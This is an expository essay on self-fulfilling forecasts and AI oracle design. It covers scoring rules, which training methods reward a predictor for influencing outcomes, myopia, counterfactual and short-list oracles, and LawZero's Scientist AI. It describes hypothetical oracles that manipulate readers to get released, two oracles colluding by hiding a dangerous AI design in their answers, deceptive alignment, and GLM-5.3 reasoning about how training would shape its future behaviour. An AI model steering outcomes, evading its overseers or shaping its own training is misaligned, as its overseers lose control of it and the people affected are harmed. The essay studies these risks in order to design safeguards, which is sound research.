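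Boeken and colleagues show how to reward both a good result and an accurate forecast when someone can specify the result they want. In the failing bank example, the regulator could pay the forecaster 1 if the bank survives, plus an accuracy bonus of at most 0.2. Steering her to Plan B would lower his average survival pay by 0.25, which is more than he could gain from the bonus. But before setting the bonus, she has to know that the two plans' chances of success differ by more than 0.2.

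Even honest forecasts for every action can lead to a bad decision if they leave out something important. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to replace its software. The new system meets its target 75% of the time and the old one 70%, so the new one looks better in forecasts that cover only whether the target is met. But the new system has a 20% chance of a major failure, compared with 5% for the old one, and the firm would keep the old system if it knew this.

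Hudson and colleagues prove that no general scoring rule can make a single forecaster supply just the details that matter. They propose rewarding a second forecaster for splitting the first one's categories in a way that changes the decision, and penalising the first when this happens. The first forecaster then has a reason to mention major failures from the start, if the second also knows about them.

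## Which training methods reward influence

At the bank where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, a forecaster trying to minimize average squared error publishes 0%, although 20% is the only forecast that equals the resulting probability. A trained model may not have goals. The forecast it learns to give depends on what its training compares, and two training procedures that use the same score at the same bank can push that forecast in opposite directions.

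The average squared error at this bank works out at 0.1 + 0.3p. As with other proper scoring rules, the effect of raising the forecast a little, per unit of p, splits into two parts:

change in average error = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The accuracy term, 2(p − f(p)), is what the forecaster would gain or lose if the chance of a run stayed the same. The influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), appears because a new forecast changes the chance of a run. A training procedure that passes only the accuracy term to the model stops lowering the forecast at 20%, where that term is zero, while one that passes both terms lowers it to 0%.

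*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between the presence of an incentive and whether it is hidden from the learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Engineers can therefore accidentally reveal a hidden incentive by changing the learning procedure, even if they don't change how the score is calculated.

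### Four ways to train the newspaper's forecaster

Suppose the old records come from a period when nobody published forecasts, and 10% of such banks had runs. The same score then leads to three different forecasts, depending on the training method.

| Training method | What it compares | Forecast it approaches | Does influence raise the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a fixed archive | A guess with something that has already happened | 10% | No |
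| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Several guesses about one known outcome | 10% | No |
| Retraining on outcomes that followed published forecasts | Each forecast with the outcome that came after it | 20% | No, though self-confirming forecasts survive |
| Selecting models by their accuracy once published | Models whose forecasts led to different outcomes | 0% | Yes |

Pretraining does not reward a model for influencing what it predicts, because the correct answers are fixed before the model predicts them. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, calls this "postdiction" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. The finished model can still cause harm when people use it, as the radiotherapy model did, but nothing in its training rewards that harm.

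Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, but it can't reward a forecast for influencing the outcome if the question has already resolved. Engineers can train language models to forecast on such questions, choosing events too recent for the model to have read about. The model may receive news articles from before the event. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. A program scores the probability against the known answer, and training makes the better-scoring reasoning more likely. Suppose a bank did have a run, and three attempts at the question end in 20%, 50% and 80%. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, so training favours the reasoning that led to 80%. Over many banks, this pulls the model towards the true frequencies. None of the attempts could have affected the depositors, who had already withdrawn their money.

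Different proper scoring rules favoured different forecasts for the bank with three fixed points. That difference would affect training only if the model's rewards depended on events that its forecasts could still change.

A forecaster trained on questions that have already resolved can't influence the events, but it may still influence the grader. If a person or another model rates its written reasoning, an answer can earn reward by being persuasive. Krueger and colleagues raise this problem for any training that uses human feedback, since a system could also improve its ratings by changing what people prefer.

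An organisation that publishes forecasts every day soon has many newly resolved questions whose outcomes followed its own forecasts. Retraining on them usually still uses only the accuracy term, because each update compares the published forecast with the outcome and treats the outcome as fixed. A procedure that rewarded influence would not keep making its own score worse, but the newspaper's average squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.13, 0.145 and about 0.153 as its forecast climbs from 0% to 10%, 15% and 17.5%.

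Byrnes explains that the influence term drops out because most neural networks learn by backpropagation. This method calculates how each parameter contributed to the error by working backwards through the program's own arithmetic, which does not include the depositors. His example is a program that happens to corrupt the computer memory where its score is stored. Backpropagation is as likely to drop this behavior as to keep it, whereas trial and error would keep and refine it. Engineers can deliberately restore the influence term by estimating f and including it in the calculation, and finding a performatively optimal model requires something like this.

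Retraining can still favour forecasts that bring themselves about. In another of Byrnes's examples, people secretly watch a program's predictions about various shares. They buy when it predicts a rise, which raises the price, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they dislike betting against shares. Its predictions of a rise keep turning out right and those of a fall wrong, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests giving the program data on who is watching and buying, so that it can learn what really causes the rises. Otherwise, as King and Mertens write in an article on the ethics of prediction, self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

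Selecting models for their accuracy on live forecasts, by contrast, rewards influence. Suppose ten towns each have a newspaper and a bank of this kind, and the owner of all ten papers regularly replaces the least accurate forecasting models with copies of the most accurate. A model that publishes a forecast of 10% has an average squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.16 for one that publishes 20%. The owner keeps the first, then replaces it with one that publishes 5%, and so on down to 0%. This can happen even if none of the models has any information about depositors. Reinforcement learning on live events has the same effect, because it reinforces published forecasts that scored well.

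The effect disappears if the models share their outcomes. Suppose the newspaper in a single town prints one model's forecast, and the owner scores all ten models on what follows. If the printed forecast is 0%, the true chance is 10%. An unpublished model that forecasts 10% then has an error of 0.09, against the published model's 0.10. The owner promotes that model, the chance rises to 15%, and a model that forecasts 15% now does better still. This process ends at 20%, because the published model's influence makes the event easier to predict for the other models too.

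Selection also needs a lot of data when the differences are small. To have an 80% chance of telling the model that prints 10% from the one that prints 20%, the owner would need about 1,200 scored forecasts from each. A newspaper that prints one forecast a month would take a century to collect them, but a video platform could collect them almost immediately.

### Whether prediction breeds agency

*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a good enough predictor would exploit its influence even under ordinary training. Suppose a model predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will record, and the staff read its predictions. If it predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob may spread rumours about her, which leads her to denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he may make peace with her, which leads her to support him. Either prediction would come true, and the essay argued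 that the model would choose whichever one led to footage it could predict better. In the most extreme version, the model finds a speech that makes its listeners repeat the speech and then kill themselves, which makes the later footage very easy to predict.

The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30% of the time, and events follow the prediction. Quarrels then make up 70% of the footage, as predicted, so training doesn't lead the model to predict more or fewer of them, though it may improve the model's predictions of a quarrel's details.

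In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company's staff argue about a machine that can predict almost anything. An intern worries that it will have to choose between several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs towards what it has observed, and might cycle forever. An economist compares the machine's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit from causing events that nobody else expected. Demski didn't intend any of them to be entirely right. The economist's comparison seems to require that the parts compete for credit on events they can affect, and ordinary gradient training doesn't obviously create that competition.

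*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019) offered $100 for a clear account of how a prediction machine could go wrong if it treated itself like any other object in the world. Maxwell compared the machine to a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, and looks for an opinion that will still be true once they have read it. Maxwell argued that ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra check. A model can't use its forecast as an input while it is still computing that forecast.

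In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger disagreed. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a model that needs a representation of itself would be simpler if it reused its own prediction machinery than if it stored a second description. Lukas Finnveden was thinking of online training and thought Maxwell was thinking of offline training. He agreed that a model trained offline would probably not learn to look for fixed points, but he expected one trained online to find them by trial and error. He also warned that engineers might let a model predict the future, train it on what happened next, and believe this was equivalent to training on fixed data.

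Finnveden seems slightly too optimistic about fixed points. In the sloping bank example, a procedure that kept every change that improved its score would go past the fixed point of 20% and end at 0%.

Vanessa Kosoy added an example in which drift looks like a preference. A machine announces either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often it has seen each. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The machine is designed on the assumption that its announcements have no effect. If it starts by announcing each half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it announces B slightly more often. If it relearned the frequencies completely after every round, its share of A announcements would halve about every 69 rounds. It ends up always announcing B, the more predictable outcome, although it never compares how predictable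 the two are. The drift comes entirely from the 1% of A announcements that are followed by B. If every announcement came true, the proportions would stay where they were, as in the corrected version of *Predictors as Agents*.

Demski pointed out that a person can supply the optimisation that the machine lacks. If someone likes to follow the machine's predictions about them, their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. They can then settle into a very predictable routine, though the person didn't intend it and the machine wasn't optimising for it.

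### What offline training leaves open

Offline training removes the reward for influence, but the finished model might still use its influence. A very capable predictor would have learned from its training data that published forecasts affect banks. It would also make many small choices while forecasting, such as which facts to attend to and which lines of reasoning to drop, and training would have shaped those choices to improve accuracy. If it has in effect learned to do whatever makes its forecasts accurate, then once they are public it could also make them accurate by changing the outcome. Its score on archived questions wouldn't reveal this.

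There are two good replies. First, gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so a model that could reliably tell live questions from archived ones would have to develop from one that sometimes confused them. The confused model would occasionally distort a forecast to steer an event that was already over. This would make its forecasts less accurate, so training would weaken the habit. Second, the same argument applies to a model that prints a picture of a paperclip whenever it recognises a live question, since that model would fit the archive equally well. Someone who expects steering in particular needs to explain why training would produce it rather than some other behaviour on live questions.

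Simplicity is the usual explanation for how a model could have a trait that training never rewarded. Byrnes argued that nothing in postdiction, where a model guesses finished text, pushes the model to choose its calculations for their effects on the outside world. Hubinger objected that the simplest model that fits the data might do this anyway. Byrnes answered that guessing finished text doesn't require planning in the real world, so a model without such plans should be simpler. Hubinger thought that planning might add little complexity to the abilities that prediction does require, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Byrnes called his claim about training a low-confidence hunch, and the exchange didn't settle the disagreement.

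A language model could also learn by imitation to steer events with its forecasts. Its training data includes forecasts that politicians and investors announced in order to influence events, and Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned an active strategy from records alone.

### What myopia rules out

One popular safeguard is to make a predictor myopic. For a reinforcement learner, this usually means training it only on the reward for the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the model's reasoning doesn't extend beyond its current answer. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

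A myopic forecaster would not sacrifice accuracy today to make tomorrow's forecasts easier. Suppose a newspaper could print one exaggerated warning that frightened depositors into moving their savings to safer banks, and its forecasts would then be easy for years. The warning would score badly this month, so a myopic forecaster would not print it.

But the same forecaster would still give 0% at the sloping bank, because the whole benefit comes in this month's score. Myopia only limits how far ahead a forecaster looks, so it can still improve its current score by influencing the outcome. To prevent this, the forecaster must also ignore its effect on the outcome of the question it is answering, as consequence invariance requires.

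Myopia may not prevent deception either. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue other aims later. This looks like giving up reward now for reward in the future, which a myopic model shouldn't do. But *Open Problems with Myopia* warns of several ways in which limiting a model's time horizon fails to rule out deception.

### Hidden incentives in small learners

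Krueger and colleagues tested whether supposedly myopic learners stay myopic when engineers add an outer layer of training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. The owner of the ten newspapers did much the same thing.

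In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the correct prediction for each was zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 immediately added about 0.25 to the average squared error, then removed all the error on the other number a step later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

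The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner played against its own previous move. Defecting earned the learner an extra half point immediately but reduced its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers gave future rewards no weight, so the learner should always have defected. Learners trained without the outer layer nearly always learned to defect, but many of those trained with it cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short.

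The effect arises partly because the outer layer works over a longer horizon than the learners do. It scores each learner at the end of an interval, when the learner is already benefiting from its earlier moves. But the effect also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection was relying on a correlation, since a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated just before and is therefore in a better position.

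They checked both explanations separately. When they replaced the outer layer with one that used reinforcement learning on the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with no outer layer. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its data mostly contained cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5, so its estimated value for defection was no higher. This is another form of the prize-and-frog mistake, because the learner treats its own action as evidence about the state it is in.

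Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its surroundings, the benefit then goes to a competitor, the next learner placed there. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The worst exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

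The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news site. At each step a reader arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the reader clicked on something. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put first, and those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 runs that used population-based training, with 20 recommenders and ten-step intervals, to 20 runs that did not. The recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site had typically lost all but one type of reader.

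The simulation guaranteed that any recommender would change its readers, so a change alone is not evidence of steering. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy gives better evidence. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training changed their readers more than the others did. Below 60%, they changed them less, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

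These experiments used tiny learners in environments designed to include an incentive to influence, and the work is six years old. It is better evidence about selection than about any current forecaster. But a platform performs much the same selection step when it tests two recommenders on separate groups of users for several months and keeps the one with the better figures. Each recommender stays with the users it has influenced, so the comparison rewards influence in the way context swapping was meant to prevent.

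*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to study such pressures in large models. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. In principle, researchers could use it to study a habit of shading forecasts towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

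### A model that considers its own training

Arguments about deceptive predictors usually assume that a model could think about how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that one language model occasionally does, based on transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests, which did not mention training or future models. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. In other cases it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding what to do.

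Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They did not try to elicit it. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of "metagaming" and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes metagaming in its own models. By the end of such training, the models sometimes reasoned at length about what a test was for and what it would reward. A model might correctly recognise a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience.

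GLM-5.3 was trying to influence its own later behaviour. It was not forecasting an outside event for a score, so it was not making self-fulfilling forecasts. The transcripts also don't show that its choices changed any later model. Self-fulfilling forecasts don't require reasoning about training, since a newspaper can produce one by copying last month's frequency.

The finding matters for offline training and myopia, which are more reassuring if a model considers only the answer it is giving. GLM-5.3 sometimes considered effects well beyond its answer, without being prompted to. A forecaster with the same habit could consider what depositors will do when they read its forecast, even if it was trained only on questions whose outcomes were already settled when they were asked.

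## Oracle designs for a world that reacts

Offline training and zero-sum scoring each remove some of the reward for influencing events. Other researchers have tried to design a whole oracle around the problem by choosing which question it answers, which answers are scored, and who decides what people get to read.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a worst case, an oracle far more intelligent than its users that gets the highest possible reward if it escapes their control. They also assumed that at least one message it could write would eventually get it released, and an ordinary oracle would write that message. They proposed two designs that should be safe and useful even under these assumptions. One oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, and the other can only choose its answers from a short list.

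### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In their counterfactual oracle, a random device decides the fate of each answer after the oracle has given it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down without any reward and then read the answer. Occasionally the device erases the answer instead. No person ever sees it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule:

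reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

Here S is the score, and I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. Its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

For example, at the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper prints nothing. Suppose the device erases 1% of answers, and an erased answer scores 1 minus its squared error.

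| Answer | Average score if erased | Average reward over all answers | True chance of a run if printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.0091 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 20% |

A forecaster scored on its published forecasts would choose 0% here, while the counterfactual oracle chooses 10%, which is correct for the months when nobody sees its answer.

Random erasure also deals with a weakness of training on archives, where a capable model might recognise a live question and treat it differently. The device acts only after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't distinguish training questions from live ones unless it can predict the device. Wei Dai explains this in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, drawing on an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano. But Dai objects to calling the design safe,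 because training might still produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current question, or one that performs badly while it adjusts to changed conditions.

### Answers about a world without readers

When the newspaper prints the oracle's 10%, the true chance of a run becomes 15%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned a fixed amount. If it was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicted 6, and after publication the company earned 7.8. The only published prediction that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on erased predictions.

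Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer based on the premise that nobody will read it describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows the premise is false.

The objection is weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. In the Covid-19 example where social distancing made every public forecast wrong, a counterfactual oracle would still have a definite answer, the number of cases to expect if nobody saw a forecast. A government deciding whether to act needs that number, whereas a depositor deciding whether to leave money in the bank needs to know the chance of a run after everyone has read the forecast.

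Even the unread answer may not describe a world without an oracle. If the newspaper prints a forecast in 99 months out of 100, depositors will notice the blank space in the other month and may take it as bad news. The erased months then show how people react when an expected forecast is missing, which may differ from how they behaved before there were any forecasts.

Erasures are also the oracle's only source of feedback. At a rate of 1%, a monthly newspaper would get one about every eight years, while a website answering a thousand questions a day would get about ten a day. Raising the rate to 50% would speed up learning but leave readers without half of the forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids losing any real answers, but the model must then correctly predict what happens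 when nobody reads an answer.

Someone must also be able to find out the correct answer after an erasure. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the device erases the oracle's answer, the doctor must still try the treatment so that the answer can be scored against the result.

### Rewards that link one answer to another

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes that a printed answer can never bring it any reward. In the table, answering 10% instead of 20% gains the oracle only 0.0001 on average. If it believed that a manipulative answer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of persuading a reader to give it a full reward of 1 later, the expected reward of about 0.0002 would exceed the gain from answering honestly. That gain shrinks as erasures become rarer, so an even smaller chance of a later reward would be enough to outweigh it.

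*Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore treats myopia as a separate property of an oracle. Erasing answers doesn't by itself make an oracle myopic.

The design can also fail if the editor replaces an erased forecast. Suppose that whenever the device erases a forecast, the editor asks a second oracle the same question and prints its answer of 10%. The first oracle is then scored on what happens after depositors have read 10%, so its best answer becomes 15%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure.

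Separate owners can cause the same problem without noticing. Suppose ten newspapers in one town each buy a counterfactual oracle with its own random device, and depositors respond to the average of the forecasts they can read. When one paper's device erases its forecast, the others still print theirs. If all ten forecasts start at 10%, each oracle learns from the cases where its answer was erased that the chance of a run is 15%, and further corrections take all the forecasts to the fixed point of 20%. At a bank with several fixed points, the forecasts could instead drift to one where depositors panic. A commenter on Dai's essay raised this problem and suggested that all the oracles share one random draw, so that their answers are all erased together.

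Armstrong later described a more deliberate version in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two oracles might each expect the other to think the same way, so that if one cooperates, the other will too. Each could hide the design of a dangerous AI in the last digits of its answer, with little loss of accuracy. If someone built that AI, it would reward the other oracle. Armstrong added that whether oracles capable of this would try it depends on how they make decisions, what they are rewarded for and what precautions people take.

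A comment on the post describes a version without such bargaining. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world without itself but with the other. Suppose both sets of numbers encode the same dangerous program, which, once running, would manipulate both markets to produce those numbers. Each forecast is then correct for the world its oracle simulates. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and erasing only one leaves the other in place. The commenter suggests that each oracle should assume that every computation like its own returns a blank, but admits that defining which computations count might be hard.

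The hidden program is far beyond the ability of a newspaper's forecaster, but the ten newspapers need only separate random devices and shared readers, not unusual intelligence.

### One answer from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded based on what happens after people read its answer. Its safety comes from being limited to a list of permitted answers, such as yes and no, none of which could persuade anyone to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke require its reward to cover only one question, because a series of answers might do harm even if each is harmless alone.

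For example, the operators might give it a list of n companies and ask which share will do best over the next week. If the chosen share comes r-th, the reward is

(n − r)/(n − 1)

With five companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst. The same approach works for some vaguer questions. A funder who wants to know which research project is most promising can fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder can judge this subjectively, without defining success in advance.

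An oracle that must choose its answer from a list can still influence the outcome. Suppose it is asked which of three shares will rise most. They would rise by 4%, 3% and 1% if it gave no answer, and investors add 5 points to whichever one it names. Any of the three then comes first if the oracle names it, so all three answers earn the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people read it. They say the worst questions to ask are those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome.

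In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Limiting the oracle to 10% and 90% would still let it choose between calm and a run, because both answers are accurate and earn the same score. A short list of allowed answers therefore protects against dangerous messages, but the oracle can still choose a dangerous forecast.

Long answers also bring back the first danger. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

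### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI that Bengio advocates, aims to train a predictor that never acquires a preference about outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x).

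The Predictor's training data are fixed before training starts, and each record is labelled with the kind of evidence it is. A direct measurement or a proved theorem counts as a fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people making them without having to accept the claims. Bengio and colleagues also hope this labelling will stop it from imitating the goals of the people who wrote the text.

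The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of prior beliefs and all the records. The loss is zero only if the Predictor gives this probability for every question. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so training can only approach it.

Under consequence invariance, no part of training may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its released answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on live events and selecting models by their accuracy after publication. Training can still include questions about consequences, such as how likely a bank run is if the newspaper prints 90%. The Predictor may be penalized for answering wrongly, but not because its answer would frighten depositors. Outcomes that follow its released answers can enter the data for later training, but only as ordinary records.

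Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Suppose someone relabels possible futures in a way that leaves the past, and all the prior probabilities, unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after the relabelling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σ stands for the relabelling. In one of their examples, a marker on a line moves one step left or right each turn, and any announced chance between 25% and 75% of a step to the right becomes the true chance. A predictor could walk the marker towards +5 without ever making a false forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

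The condition prevents this because left and right are interchangeable in the example. If the predictor pushes right at +3, it has to push left at −3, which is the wrong direction for reaching +5. But it could still steer towards 0, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. Evidence about a bank usually makes either a run or a calm month more likely than the other, so the two aren't interchangeable and the definition seems to offer less protection there. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition's strength depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse how many there are.

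### Releasing an answer that stays true

Consequence invariance doesn't determine which number to publish. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that during training the Predictor only answers hypothetical questions about how likely the event would be if it were to output q. The designers treat the released answer as an intervention, so being told that the newspaper printed 90% changes the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the bank's past. This avoids the mistake in the prize-and-frog game.

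Ordinary code outside the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, then decides what to release. It looks for a number that satisfies a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

The Predictor must still assign probability q after accounting for people reading q. If the Predictor knows f, this condition is the fixed-point equation again, and the forecast for the sloping bank is 20%. If no number satisfies the condition, as with the school's 70% threshold for extra help, the Scaffold can release the number that comes closest.

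When several numbers satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people have written down and can audit. One permitted criterion is to prefer the number with the lower predicted chance of some specified harm. The Scaffold also withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of that harm too far above their level if it stayed silent. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

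Suppose the specified harm is a run on the bank that has three correct forecasts, and that the chance of a run is 30% if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 10% would lower the log-odds of a run, while printing 60% would raise them by 1.25 and printing 90% by 3.04. With a limit of 0.5 on the increase, the Scaffold would print 10%. A forecaster maximising its quadratic score at the same bank would announce that a run is certain.

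So the Scientist AI as a whole does deliberately influence depositors. The difference is that a person chose the goal and other people can read it. They can also dispute it, because depositors at a bank that deserves to fail may be better off running.

Small effects can also add up across answers. If an answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, a 1% chance becomes about 1.05%, which hardly matters. But if the effects of a hundred such answers added up, the chance would reach 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the total risk stays acceptable even when the honest posterior makes the forecasts.

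### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

An imperfect predictor might underestimate harm often enough to get dangerous answers past the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its checked answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem says that, at every step of training,

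probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose we generate a huge number of predictors with random initial settings and sort them into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance that training produced a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If C_bad were a million, the theorem's upper bound on that chance would be 1, which is true of any probability.

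The bound holds because the chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, and by definition no band's share can exceed the product. The result therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not prove it.

They illustrate the argument for a small R_shell with a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The Predictor checks each reply, so for this harm to occur it would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10 to the power of −20,000.

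Independence is doubtful, though. A neural network that misclassifies one kind of flattery as harmless will probably do so in thousands of conversations, so a single error could produce all 10,000. The share might then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that the argument weakens if dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

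The argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A run on a fragile bank may not qualify, because a single prediction could start it. In that case the theorem would still hold, but there would be little reason to expect R_shell to be small.

The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. Nobody can compute either factor directly. A search for dangerous predictors could show that an estimate of R_shell is too low, but finding none would not prove that the estimate is right.

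Bengio and colleagues also prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They assume that training can come close to it, that the labelled data give statements their intended meanings, and that the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data didn't reveal. It also doesn't cover misuse by people.

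This is still mainly a design on paper. Bengio and colleagues specify the requirements for labelling the data but don't provide a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since that is why anyone consults it, and tries to remove the oracle's choice between fixed points. His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and a high forecast will bring in money and effort. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, though 0.8 is unstable, like the 60% forecast at the bank. The question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them, but the choice would affect whether the company survives. A capable system could in principle learn to choose the forecasts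 that lead to outcomes it prefers.

He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set C of probabilities. A natural requirement is that announcing C should lead to a true probability inside C. But the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

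Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "between 10% and 40%" may decide to act as if the answer had been 15%. Let f(C′) be the probability that results if people act on a smaller set C′. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result in this way:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

The subsets include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so C always contains the baseline probability f(∅). Many sets may satisfy the equation, but by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set.

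The set starts with the baseline, and each step adds the reactions to every subset of what is already there. In Heitzig's worked version of the start-up, the baseline is 40%. People who act on 40% bring about 31%, so the set becomes 40% and 31%. Acting on 31% leads to 23%, and acting on the pair leads to 27%, so the next set has four members. Further steps give everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The set never reaches 80% or 90%, because the baseline is below the unstable forecast of 80% and reactions lead downwards from the baseline.

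A simpler version allows only intervals. It assumes that the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual members. The answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the sloping bank, the oracle reports "10% to 20%". (The start-up example breaks the assumption about ranges, because a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 40%. This is why its smallest set has gaps.)

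### What a range is worth to the reader

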